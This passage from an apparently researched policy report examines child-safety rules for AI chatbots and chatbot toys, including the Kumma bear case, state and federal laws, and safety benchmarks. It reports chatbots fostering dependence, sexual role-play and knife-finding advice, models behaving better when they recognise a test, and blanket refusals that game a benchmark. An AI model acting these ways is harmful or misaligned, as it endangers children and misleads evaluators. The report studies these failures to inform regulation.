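2. The operating system or app store turns the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. The chatbot app must request this signal when a user downloads and opens it.
4. Once the company receives the signal, the law treats it as having actual knowledge of the user's age range.

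A website in a browser may get no such signal, in which case the company must use a method that satisfies rules the attorney general is writing. The draft rules accept facial age estimation and government identification, but not a self-declared age or a minimum age in the terms of service. The operating system, however, does not have to verify the age it collects, so a false age typed into a phone can satisfy the law.

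From July 2027, a company that allows children must also

- assess the risks to children before it releases or substantially changes a chatbot, including physical harm, severe psychological harm and intrusions on privacy;
- publish a child safety policy;
- respond to a credible and imminent threat of suicide by notifying a linked parent or giving the child a direct way to reach a crisis line;
- turn off persistent memory and push notifications by default;
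- provide parental controls and undergo independent audits.

Memory is one of the features that make a chatbot a companion, so turning it off by default makes the character less like a friend. Some teenagers will turn it back on if they can, but there is some evidence that people keep default settings. In an experiment by the British regulator Ofcom on a mock social media platform, 95% of participants had kept the protective defaults by the end, though people may behave differently in an app they love.

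A company that identifies and excludes minors avoids most of these duties and needs only to check ages and publish how it does so. This may encourage more companies to follow Character.AI's example, which would protect children from bad chatbots but also deprive them of useful ones. The law applies to whoever makes the chatbot available to Californians, usually the company that deploys the app. A foundation model developer therefore has these duties for its own chatbot but not necessarily for another company's app that runs on its model.

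### New York's stricter law

New York's first chatbot law had no special protections for minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a newer law on October 28, 2026, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires companies to verify users' ages and offer at least one method that does not rely only on government ID, according to *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026).

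A chatbot may not claim to users under 18 that it has emotions or a personal relationship with them, or ask them unprompted emotional questions. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully collected data. Losing a model could cost a company that trains its own far more than the fine.

The Express Tribune's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026) reports that the law also bars chatbots from presenting their replies to minors as personal opinions. Tech:NYC, an industry group, objects to the law's "vague language" and warns that companies could cut teenagers off from tutoring and coding tools. The concern is reasonable, because it is unclear whether a chatbot would be giving a personal opinion if it answered a student who asked whether her essay was persuasive with "I think the second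 paragraph is weak". Courts blocked parts of California's design code because companies could not tell what its terms meant.

### The House and Senate packages

The House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act by 267 votes to 117 on June 29, 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). It combines more than a dozen bills and includes safeguards for minors who use chatbots. The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own package on August 5. That vote sent the main bill to the Senate floor, but the two chambers still have to resolve their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*).

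The main dispute is over a duty of care, a general legal obligation to prevent harm. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) says the Senate bill would require social media platforms to prevent harms including eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety. The House would require only reasonable policies against a shorter list of harms, such as sexual exploitation, threats of violence and drugs. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the House package "toothless". Critics of the duty of care say platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid being sued.

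That dispute mostly concerns social media. For chatbots, the Senate package would require privacy safeguards and "family accounts" through which parents manage a child's use, according to *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026). The value of these accounts depends on how many parents set them up.

Preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws, may matter more to AI companies. The House deal sets a minimum standard, so states such as Connecticut and New York could keep stricter rules. But the White House has pushed to preempt state AI laws, and in June the Senate bill's sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, was negotiating with it over a package that would override some of them. A weak federal law that overrode state laws could leave children with less protection than they will have in 2027 if Congress passes nothing.

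### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Online Safety Act already covers most of the chatbots that children use, but some fall outside it because of how they work. In *Growing up in the online world* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026), the government promises to close this gap for illegal content. It will also restrict sexual chatbot features and require chatbots to impose regular breaks on under-18s, except for chatbots typically used in business or customer service. It has not decided how long or how frequent the breaks will be, and it plans to introduce the regulations by July 2027. In its consultation, 59% of people aged 16 to 21 wanted restrictions on chatbots that encourage longer conversations.

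A mandatory break is stronger than the reminder in California's first law, because a teenager could dismiss the reminder and keep typing. But a break could interrupt a conversation about suicide, so the regulations will need an exception or a way to connect the child to help first.

The European Union has no law specifically about companion chatbots. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026 it has also required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, or 13 with parental consent. Italy has gone further by requiring a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses AI.

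### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

If courts treat a chatbot's replies as protected speech, American rules about what it may say to a child will have to pass the kind of scrutiny that California's ban on selling violent video games failed. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words, regardless of who or what produced them. People do have a right to read books the government dislikes, and a chatbot can explain history or politics as a book does.

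In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let Character.AI assert its users' rights but declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind a chatbot. Critics of the company's argument add that nobody at the company chose or even saw the words Sewell Setzer read.

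The case settled before an appeals court could review this reasoning, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. Among the new rules, California's memory default should be easier to defend in court than New York's limits on opinions and expressions of emotion, because it regulates a feature and the use of data rather than what the chatbot says.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

The maker of a defective product can be liable for injuries the product causes even if the maker was not careless. American courts have traditionally applied this rule to physical goods but not to the ideas in a book or film. Conway held that Character.AI was a product insofar as Garcia's claims concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Design and ideas are hard to separate when the alleged defect is a tendency to say certain things.

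She also let Garcia proceed on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the product, because the model's technology allegedly came from Google. If other courts agree, a foundation model developer could share liability for an injury caused by another company's app.

The European Union's new product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product and covers medically recognized psychological harm. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. The eight American states avoided the question of whether ChatGPT is a product, because consumer protection law instead requires them to prove that OpenAI deceived or unfairly harmed people.

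## AI toys: one product, two responsible companies

Toys that run on chatbots fall under product safety law, privacy law and the terms AI companies set for others who use their models. The best-documented example is Kumma, a $99 teddy bear with a speaker inside, made by the Singapore company FoloToy.

### The Kumma case

In 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that publishes a yearly toy safety report, bought four AI toys. Researchers asked the toys about dangerous objects, sex, drugs and religion, in short exchanges and in conversations of ten minutes to an hour (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*). One toy could not hold an internet connection long enough to be tested.

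In short exchanges, the other three toys usually dodged mature topics or referred the user to an adult. In longer ones, Kumma's safeguards failed. The bear, running on its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, explained sex positions and introduced role-play between teachers and students without being asked. It also told researchers where to find knives, pills and matches. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket, stayed within its limits in long conversations. Miko 3, a small robot, mostly did not retain earlier questions, so its conversations had little chance to drift into mature topics.

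The researchers brought up "kink" themselves, and PIRG concedes that a child is unlikely to do so. But a small child could easily ask where the knives are.

The companies then acted quickly:

1. PIRG published its findings on November 13, 2025. A day later OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.
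2. FoloToy withdrew Kumma and its other AI toys, its chief executive told CNN, as CP24's *Sales of AI enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice* (2025) reports. FoloToy later stressed that the pause "was not a regulatory requirement".
3. FoloToy announced on November 25 that it had carried out a safety audit, according to MustShareNews' *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension for giving advice*. Two days later the bear was on sale at the old price, The Star's *AI teddy back on the market* (2025) found.
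4. In December PIRG reported that Kumma no longer explained kinks or how to light a match.

FoloToy's bear was off the market for less than two weeks. A year later, PIRG found that it still did better than before, cutting off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats. FoloToy credits new safety rules in its cloud system. That may be right, but the company had also lost its authorized access to OpenAI's models and received a lot of bad publicity, so the tests cannot show which of these mattered most.

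### Who controlled what

| | OpenAI | FoloToy |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained GPT-4o and its refusals | Made it the default and let users switch to other models |
| Character and voice | Set policies that customers had to follow | Gave the bear its voice and its greeting as "your best AI friend" |
| Filters | Offered detection tools and monitored use | Could add rules of its own in the cloud |
| Child's data | Received what FoloToy sent | Collected the child's speech and decided what to send |
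| Child's age | Barred under-13s from ChatGPT | Gave no age range and no age setting |

The choice of model makes responsibility harder to assign. Kumma gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match after the researchers switched it to a model from Mistral, a French company, so cutting off OpenAI's models would not have prevented that answer.

In other cases, an outsider may not know which model a toy uses. Murray and colleagues found OpenAI and Perplexity listed in the fine print of Curio's privacy policy among the companies that might receive a child's information. Miko's packaging did not identify a model. When PIRG criticized the Alilo Smart AI Bunny in December 2025, OpenAI had to check whether Alilo was using its service.

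### Why a supplier's ban can fail

OpenAI told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use any of its models, but it let toymakers build products on them, provided the toymakers kept minors safe. Google's stricter terms forbid developers to use its models in products for minors. Landymore reports in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that PIRG still found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Gemini.

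Toymakers usually reach these models through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one company's software use another's. When a child speaks, the toymaker's system typically turns the speech into text, adds its own instructions and sends both to the model developer. The model returns a text reply, which the toymaker's system turns into speech in the bear's voice.

The developer sees a business account and some text, but not the child. "Where are the knives?" looks the same whether it comes from a five-year-old or an adult cooking in a rented apartment. OpenAI's software for detecting harmful uses may catch sexual content involving minors, but it is much less likely to catch an ordinary question that is dangerous only because of who is asking. The toymaker's instructions may mention children, but a careless or dishonest toymaker can leave that out.

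Developers could at least ask customers what they are building. In a study published in March 2026, PIRG tried to sign up with five developers. Landymore reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions, and that only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes each time. According to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, PIRG had signed up as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", a name that suggested the product might be for children. YouTube, by comparison, makes channel owners state whether their videos are for children.

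A suspended customer may also come back. In March 2026 FoloToy was still advertising access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI said the company's access was still revoked. FoloToy may have made a false claim or opened an account under another name. OpenAI did not explain the discrepancy.

Suspension is still useful because it is fast. OpenAI acted within a day, whereas the CPSC must normally give a manufacturer 15 days' notice before publicly naming a product. But OpenAI acted only after a consumer group had bought the bear and talked to it for up to an hour. OpenAI could buy toys and run the same test itself.

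### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A toymaker can download them, retrain the model and run it on its own servers. The developer then has no account to suspend and no conversations to monitor, and may never learn that the toy exists. The developer can use its license to forbid use in children's products, but to enforce that ban it would have to find the toymaker and sue, perhaps in another country.

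Another possible explanation for FoloToy's claim is that the company switched to a model whose weights OpenAI has published. GPT-5.1 is not one of those models, so the advertising would have been wrong about the version, but the bear could still have run on OpenAI's technology after the suspension.

A downloaded model has some advantages for children. The toymaker does not have to send a child's words to another AI company, and a small enough model could run inside the toy without the internet. The model also stays the same until the toymaker changes it, so a safety test would stay valid for longer. But a rule that relies on the model's developer to police toys cannot work for these products, so lawmakers would have to put the duties on the toymaker, the importer or the shop.

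### Toys on sale in 2026

Later tests found similar problems in toys other than Kumma. In January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) judged 27% of the responses from three AI toys unsuitable for children, including some about drugs and self-harm. The testers probably tried harder than a child would to get unsuitable responses, so the share in ordinary use may be lower.

Two of the seven toys PIRG tested for its November 2026 report gave sexually explicit answers, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The GoLabs AI Panda listed ten places to look for knives. The Alilo bunny, which is marketed for children as young as three, failed for the second year running, although Alilo had promised a rigorous review after the first test. The kind of publicity that preceded Kumma's improvement was not enough to fix the bunny. Carley (2026),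 in *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*, describes another toy, a yeti made by Ebloma, that guided users to batteries and plastic bags.

These groups campaign for stricter rules, and their researchers are adults who deliberately test the toys' limits. Their results are good evidence that the safeguards can fail, but they do not show how often a child hears such answers or whether any child has been hurt.

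On November 23, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show they are safe. Campaigners had found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as three but gave 16 to 18 in the age settings. Amazon replied that sellers must obey the law, so the toys stay on sale wherever they are legal. According to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026), Amazon, Walmart and Macy's have removed two of the tested toys.

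Some of the caution has come from toymakers. Combs (2025) reports that Mattel, which announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2025, delayed its plans for an AI toy.

### What American law covers

The mandatory American toy standard covers physical hazards such as small parts, magnets and accessible batteries. An AI teddy bear could meet that standard and still tell a four-year-old where to find matches. The Consumer Product Safety Commission could argue that such answers make the toy a substantial hazard, but that would be a new use of its powers.

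COPPA covers an AI toy's data more clearly. A toy for five-year-olds is plainly directed to children, so its maker needs a parent's consent before the toy records a child's voice. In March 2026 a group of senators asked the FTC to act on AI toys, citing PIRG's findings that some toys misrepresented how they handled data or failed to obtain consent (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

The closest precedent is the FTC's 2025 case against Apitor, a Chinese company that sells programmable toy robots. Children controlled the robots, which were not chatbots, with a phone app, and the Android version required users to turn on location sharing. The government alleged that the app contained another Chinese company's code, which collected children's precise locations without their parents' consent. Apitor agreed to a $500,000 penalty, but the settlement suspended payment because the company could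 not afford it.

An AI toymaker, like an app developer, can therefore be liable for data that another company's code collects. But a small foreign company may have no money to pay a penalty. And as with *Fortnite*'s voice chat, a parent's consent to the data collection would have satisfied COPPA without changing what Kumma told children.

The FTC can also sue a company that deceives parents about safety or privacy. Curio's app promised that its toys "don't discuss adult themes, violence, politics or other sensitive subjects", while FoloToy's website did not claim robust safeguards. That promise exposed Curio to more legal risk than FoloToy, although Curio's toy did better in the tests. Ropet, a robotic pet, is a stronger candidate for a deception case because PIRG found in 2026 that it took photos in "Minor Mode", which its maker claims prevents new ones.

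### What European law covers

The European Union's new toy safety regulation addresses the problem more directly. Manufacturers assessing a toy's safety will have to consider, where relevant, the risks that digital features pose to children's mental health. The regulation entered into force on January 1, 2026, but most of it does not apply until August 1, 2030. Until then, toys must meet a 2009 directive that concentrates on physical, chemical and electrical dangers. Separate rules have required internet-connected toys to protect personal data since August 2025.

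The revised product liability directive takes effect much sooner, in December 2026. It lets an injured person claim compensation from both the maker of a defective product and the maker of a defective component, including software. A model that a toy reaches over the internet probably counts as a component. If the toymaker is outside the EU, the family may be able to claim from the importer or, if there is none, from the company that stores and ships the toy.

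Suppose a child burns herself after a toy bear explains how to light a match. Her family could sue both the toymaker and the model's developer. The developer has a defense if the defect came from the design of the finished toy, so it could argue that its model was suitable for adults and that the toymaker's mistake was putting it in a bear. The family could reply that the developer knew toymakers were using the model. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a toymaker builds such a model into a bear, the toymaker is liable for the model's defects and the developer is not.

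A parent who discovers an obscene conversation has no claim for compensation unless it caused a medically recognized injury.

### California's moratorium

California has gone furthest by banning the manufacture and sale of toys that contain companion chatbots. The governor signed the law, SB 867, on September 10, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, too late to cover the 2026 Christmas season, and expires four years later. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, describes it as the first such law in the country and says it will give lawmakers time to write proper standards. The Senate passed it unanimously and the Assembly passed it 74–1. In December, consumer advocates were urging other states to ban AI toys, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026).

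The first version of SB 867 covered toys for children aged 12 or younger, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill prohibiting sale of toys with companion chatbots (SB 867) was introduced*. By June the bill covered toys for anyone under 18, and the final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), lowered the limit to under 16.

The ban applies to the toy whether its model comes through an API or from a download, and retailers are liable as well as manufacturers. Retailers asked legislators to punish only those who knowingly sell a banned toy, but the final text has no such condition. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026), an injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This gives a large retailer a reason to check what it stocks, even if American courts can't reach the toymaker.

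Toymakers may still look for ways around the definitions. A company could remove the toy's memory and argue that, without a lasting relationship, it no longer contains a companion chatbot. A child would be less likely to confide in the toy, but it could still tell the child where to find knives. A company could also relabel its bear for people aged 16 and over, as sellers of magnet sets relabeled theirs for adults. That should be harder here, because the law covers products "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for younger children's play, and a listing that recommends the bear for three-year-olds would be strong evidence that the law applies.

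The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objects that the law is too broad and will deny children useful technology. The objection has some force, since PIRG itself cites a study in which a chatbot improved elementary school pupils' results in English as a foreign language, and a careful toymaker cannot escape the ban by passing a safety test. But no accepted test for an AI toy's conversation exists yet, and SB 867 does not order any agency to write one. If there is still no test when the ban expires in 2031, the toys can return under the same rules as before.

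## Which mechanisms worked, and which fit model developers and app deployers

California's ban on chatbot toys gives lawmakers until 2031 to decide what should replace it. The earlier cases can help them decide, because companies responded very differently to different kinds of rules.

### The cases compared

| Mechanism and case | What got it adopted | Main evasion | Enforcement | Effect on companies | Effect on children | Strength of evidence |
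|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent rule: COPPA | FTC survey of websites | Minimum age of 13 in the terms of service | About two federal cases a year | Children's sites asked for less data; hidden tracking spread | Unknown | Fair on companies, none on children |
| Compulsory labels: YouTube | Complaint by advocacy groups | Wrong labels | FTC order, plus YouTube's software | Children's channels made 18% fewer videos | Less tracking; the rest unknown | Strong on output |
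| Design duty: Britain's code | Campaign in Parliament | Possible drift from defaults to parental controls | Fines under data protection law | Private accounts and other new defaults | Unknown | Fair; no comparison group |
| Programming quota: American television | Decline in educational programs | Cartoons relabeled as education | License renewal | Three hours a week became normal | Nobody tested learning | Good on hours, weak on quality |
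| Advertising limits: Britain (2007) and Quebec | Childhood obesity, in Britain | Commercials moved to family programs | Regulators | Junk-food ads left children's programs in Britain | Fewer fast-food purchases in Quebec; disputed in Britain | Fair |
| End-user tool: V-chip | Pressure in Congress over television | None needed | Duty to install the chip | New televisions had the chip | About 8% of families in a field study had it on | Strong on use |
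| Age rating: video games | Senate hearings | Parents bought the games | Undercover shoppers and store policies | Sales to unaccompanied children fell from 85% to 13% of attempts | Little sign that fewer children played | Strong on sales |
| Performance standard: medicine caps | Poisonings | Caps left off, pills moved | Test on panels of children | New packaging | Prescription drug deaths about 45% below projection | Fairly strong |
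| Product standards and bans: walkers, magnets | Injuries | Magnets relabeled for adults | Tests, recalls and lawsuits | Safer walkers; magnets withdrawn | Fewer injuries | Fairly strong |
| Lawsuits and new laws: chatbots | Deaths of teenagers | False ages | Private and state lawsuits | New safeguards, some within days | Unknown | Weak on causes |
| Supplier's terms: AI toys | Tests by a consumer group | Other models or accounts | Suspension by OpenAI | One bear returned with better safeguards | Unknown | A few toys |

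Only the caps, the product standards and Quebec's advertising ban have evidence of a benefit beyond a change in the companies' own conduct. None required a parent to change a setting. But the comparison favors rules about physical injury, because hospitals record poisonings, while there is no such record of the friendships a teenager gave up for a chatbot, so "unknown" in the table does not mean that a rule failed.

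### Five conditions for success

Five conditions might explain why some rules worked. The cases are too few for a statistical test, but a counterexample can show that a condition is unnecessary or insufficient.

**Easily measured compliance** helped with medicine caps, which can be tested by timing a panel of four-year-olds as they try to open them. But someone has to take the measurement. The limit on advertising minutes was as precise for cable as for broadcast television, yet one cable network exceeded it 591 times. The measurement also has to track the harm. British broadcasters obeyed the 2007 food advertising rules almost perfectly while the commercials moved elsewhere, and the standard for inclined sleepers allowed a slope that was easy to measure but dangerous. Rules can also change behavior without an easy measurement. Companies changed their defaults under Britain's design code,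 even though nobody can easily measure "the best interests of the child".

**A duty works better when it falls on whoever controls the feature.** YouTube could switch off personalized ads on thousands of channels at once, while small app developers were liable under COPPA for other companies' code, which they often misunderstood. But control isn't enough on its own, as with the V-chip, where the television makers' duty ended once they had installed the chip.

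**A breach costs more than it earns.** Suppose a breach earns a company $1 million, the penalty is $10 million and the chance of getting caught is 5%. The expected penalty is $500,000, so the breach pays. Doubling the penalty would raise the expected penalty only to $1 million, which equals the gain. Raising the chance of detection to 20% instead would raise it to $2 million. COPPA's problem was mainly the low chance of detection. Game stores are a counterexample because no law punished them for selling violent games to children, although refusing cost them little. A low cost doesn't guarantee compliance, since most makers of liquid medicines left out a flow restrictor that cost pennies.

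**Companies can't easily avoid the rule.** Sellers got around earlier rules by relabeling magnets for adults, websites by setting a minimum age of 13, and NBC by making its educational programs for teenagers. A rule with narrow exemptions can still work if it covers most products, as the packaging rule did while allowing some ordinary packages and caps.

**The fix does not spoil the product for adults.** The government changed its test for child-resistant packaging in 1995 because older people struggled with the caps. But the V-chip achieved little despite placing no burden on adults. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks, which do burden them. This condition better predicts whether a rule will attract opposition than whether it will protect children.

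The conditions about control and exits hold up best, provided the company remains responsible for the safeguard after installing it and an outsider checks it.

### What each mechanism would ask of AI companies

| Mechanism | Foundation model developer | App deployer | Whether the conditions hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent rule | Train on children's conversations only with a parent's consent | Ask a parent before storing what a child says | Poorly: a company can set a minimum age and stop asking |
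| Design duty | Build a mode for minors that deployers can switch on | Start minors with memory and notifications off | Well for named features, poorly for general duties |
| Performance standard | Report how often the model fails in a set test | Pass the test with the finished product | Well if the test can find rare failures |
| Pre-market testing | Test each new model before release | Test again after changing the model or instructions | Well for large companies; costly for small ones |
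| Programming quota | Little | Offer a minimum amount of educational material | Poorly: nobody can define it cheaply |
| Advertising limit | Keep paid recommendations out of the model's answers to minors | Show minors no ads | Well for separate ads, poorly for hidden ones |
| Age rating | State which ages the model suits | Rate the app and accept an outside check | Only if app stores enforce it |
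| End-user tool | Supply controls that deployers can build on | Offer them and report how many families use them | Poorly: the duty usually ends at installation |
| Liability after harm | Share liability for defects in the model | Pay for harm from the finished product | Well for rich companies, poorly for small foreign ones |

Tests with simulated teenagers show how much a deployer can fix without the developer's help. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and an AI model that played users aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote the 106 basic scenarios. In about half the conversations, the chatbot also received instructions that a deployer could write. These stated the user's age and told the chatbot to put safety first and avoid romance and emotional dependence.

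| Failure | No added instructions | With added instructions |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Crossing romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

A deployer can therefore prevent much of the romance and dependence with a few paragraphs of instructions, though many replies improved only from failing a criterion to partly meeting it. The instructions did not improve replies to a teenager who only hints at suicide. Training models to recognize hints would not be enough either. When a chatbot's saved reasoning identified a risk but left out some of the needed steps, 58% of its replies still failed, compared with 66% when it missed the risk. Fixing these gaps is mainly a job for developers.

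The choice of model also matters, since failure rates ranged from 7.5% to 43.6% across models even with the added instructions. A deployer that compares models can avoid the worst ones, as Pebble did when it changed suppliers after running a test called KORA.

A deployer can also pass on a child's age with little effort. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) put the same 500 questions to 13 models in three ways. On a five-point scale, answers improved by 0.9 points when the wording suggested a child was asking, and by 1.7 points when an instruction said the user was 7 to 11. A law could require developers to provide a setting for the user's age range and require deployers to fill it in. The setting would have to be compulsory, because most app developers ignored Facebook's optional one.

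A deployer can also do a lot of damage. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations between simulated users of various ages in a suicidal crisis and chatbots in the form the public uses. They counted the conversations with at least five instances of harmful behavior, such as encouraging a plan or discouraging professional care. The share was 77% for Replika and 85% to 93% for three Character.AI characters, but 17% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. The study does not show whether the companion apps' instructions, their models or other design choices caused the difference. Whatever the cause, a parent could not learn how the finished app behaves from a test of the underlying model alone.

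### Advertising in chatbots

Some chatbots already carry advertising. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites reports that within six weeks the ads were bringing in money at a rate of about $100 million a year. They may appear below replies on the free plan and the cheap Go subscription. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), OpenAI says it labels the ads and they do not influence answers. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads.

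OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* says that teenagers currently see no ads on any plan. The Blaze reports that the rule covers anyone OpenAI believes to be under 18. Outsiders can check for ads with test accounts, and OpenAI controls the ads. The rule's weakness is that a 14-year-old whose account looks like an adult's will see them. A rule modeled on Quebec's would also ban ads aimed at children, such as a toy ad below an answer about fourth-grade fractions, on every account.

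If lawmakers ban only separate ads, companies may move the selling into the conversation. Something similar seems to have happened on TikTok. European law forbids platforms to target ads at minors by profiling them, but *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, found that 751 of the 1,346 ads it detected were undisclosed. Chatbots can also promote products within their answers. In an experiment in *Just Ask for a Table*, most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much after a gentle instruction from the operator. Users could often prevent this by asking for a comparison table, but few young children would think to do so.

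*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, an August 2026 report by the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), describes one federal bill that would ban targeted ads in chatbots and another that would ban all ads. It opposes both because advertising pays for free services, and would require disclosure instead. The fall in output on YouTube's children's channels supports its point about funding. But disclosure does little for children under seven, who do not understand what advertising is for, as the FTC's staff found in the 1970s. For them, a ban on paid recommendations makes more sense than disclosure.

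### A packaging test for chatbots

A medicine cap can pass after a test on as few as 50 children because the rule allows up to one child in five to open the package. A chatbot's worst failures have to be much rarer, which makes them hard to find in testing.

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong. A service that has a million conversations a day with minors would then have about 100 such failures a day. The chance that a tester sees no failures in *n* conversations is 0.9999 to the power *n*.

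| Test conversations | Chance of seeing no failure | What a clean result rules out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | More than about 1 failure in 330 |
| 10,000 | 37% | More than about 1 failure in 3,300 |
| 30,000 | 5% | More than about 1 failure in 10,000 |

A company could therefore run 1,000 clean conversations and learn very little. Mock and colleagues ran more than 30,000, but only about 900 for each chatbot under each set of instructions.

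Testers can save a lot of work by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose one conversation in 200 involves self-harm, and the chatbot fails badly in one in 50 of those. The overall rate is again one in 10,000, but about 150 test conversations about self-harm give a 95% chance of seeing a failure. This works only for dangers somebody has thought of. The conversations must also differ from one another, since 30,000 versions of ten scripts may all miss the same problem.

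A test modeled on the packaging rule could work like this:

1. The regulator publishes a short list of severe failures, such as describing a suicide method, starting sexual role-play or telling a small child where to find knives. Each must be clear enough for two reviewers to agree on.
2. Testers use the finished product, including its character, instructions and filters.
3. A simulated child of a stated age holds each conversation.
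4. The simulated child then pushes back when the chatbot refuses. This corresponds to the moment when the tester shows children how to open the cap.
5. People review every conversation that the grading software flags, and a random sample of the rest.
6. A separate set of ordinary questions checks that the chatbot is still useful, as the adult panel does for caps.

The pushback matters because, in Mock and colleagues' study, it raised failure rates on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse by 10 to 12 percentage points when the chatbots had no added instructions. Human review matters because the software wrongly flags some conversations. If it did so for one in 1,000, a test of 30,000 conversations would produce 30 false alarms and about three real failures.

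If a test left out ordinary questions, a company could pass it by making its chatbot useless. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot that answered every risky prompt with the same one-line refusal would pass 99.9% of its test. Such a refusal could hurt a child who needs help. Arif and colleagues found that, when nothing showed that the user was a child, 84% of replies about self-harm refused without giving adequate guidance.

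### Existing benchmarks and their limits

Researchers have built several benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, that could supply parts of such a test. *CAREBench* has 500 prompts, and failure rates for seven models ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58% for GPT-5.4. Most of its categories concern people who use AI to harm children, so these rates do not measure how often a child would get a bad answer. *KORA*, which Herlin describes in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, covers 25 kinds of risk, and the average model failed in nearly half of the scenarios. Failure rates from the two benchmarks are not comparable, because each defines failure differently and uses cases selected to be hard.

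Earlier benchmarks covered other parts of the problem. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali et al., 2025) treated children aged 7 to 12 separately from teenagers, and *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) simulated four stages of development. *MinorBench* found that the same model's refusals varied greatly with the deployer's instructions. *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei et al., 2025) tested 47 models and found that the more interactive ones tended to be less suitable for children, which is a problem for companies whose income depends on long conversations.

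KORA's test of finished apps comes closest to a test for deployers. It covers 11 products and combines simulated conversations with 22 checks of features such as account settings, according to KORA's description of its method.

An update can make any test result obsolete. GPT-5.5 did much better on *CAREBench* than GPT-5.4, and the next version of a product could do worse. Liao and colleagues note that companion apps change without public version numbers, so an outsider may not know that a result no longer applies. Unlike a child-resistant cap, a chatbot would need a new test after each substantial change to its model or instructions, and smaller checks in between. The developer could test the model once and the deployer could test what it added, which would limit the cost for a small deployer.

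Long conversations are another gap. Conversations in *SAFE-Teen* and the companion-app study lasted at most 20 exchanges. Arif and colleagues found that many models' answers got worse within five exchanges, even when the model knew the child's age, mostly because the models fell back on generic refusals and became less supportive. None of these studies covers months of use, such as a teenager talking to the same character every night for three months.

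Models can also recognize a test and behave better than they would with a child. An unconvincing simulated child makes the test easier to recognize. Human reviewers judged only 70% of the messages from Arif and colleagues' simulated child to be clearly childlike. Companies can train their models on published test questions, so Krishna-Kumar and colleagues kept some prompts secret for later use.

The best remedy may be undercover testing, which the FTC used on game stores. A regulator's testers could open ordinary accounts and use them as teenagers do for weeks, and the regulator could then publish the results by company. Companies already know how to do this kind of testing. Ticong (2026), in *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*, reports that Meta's contractors used fake teenage accounts to test competitors' chatbots.

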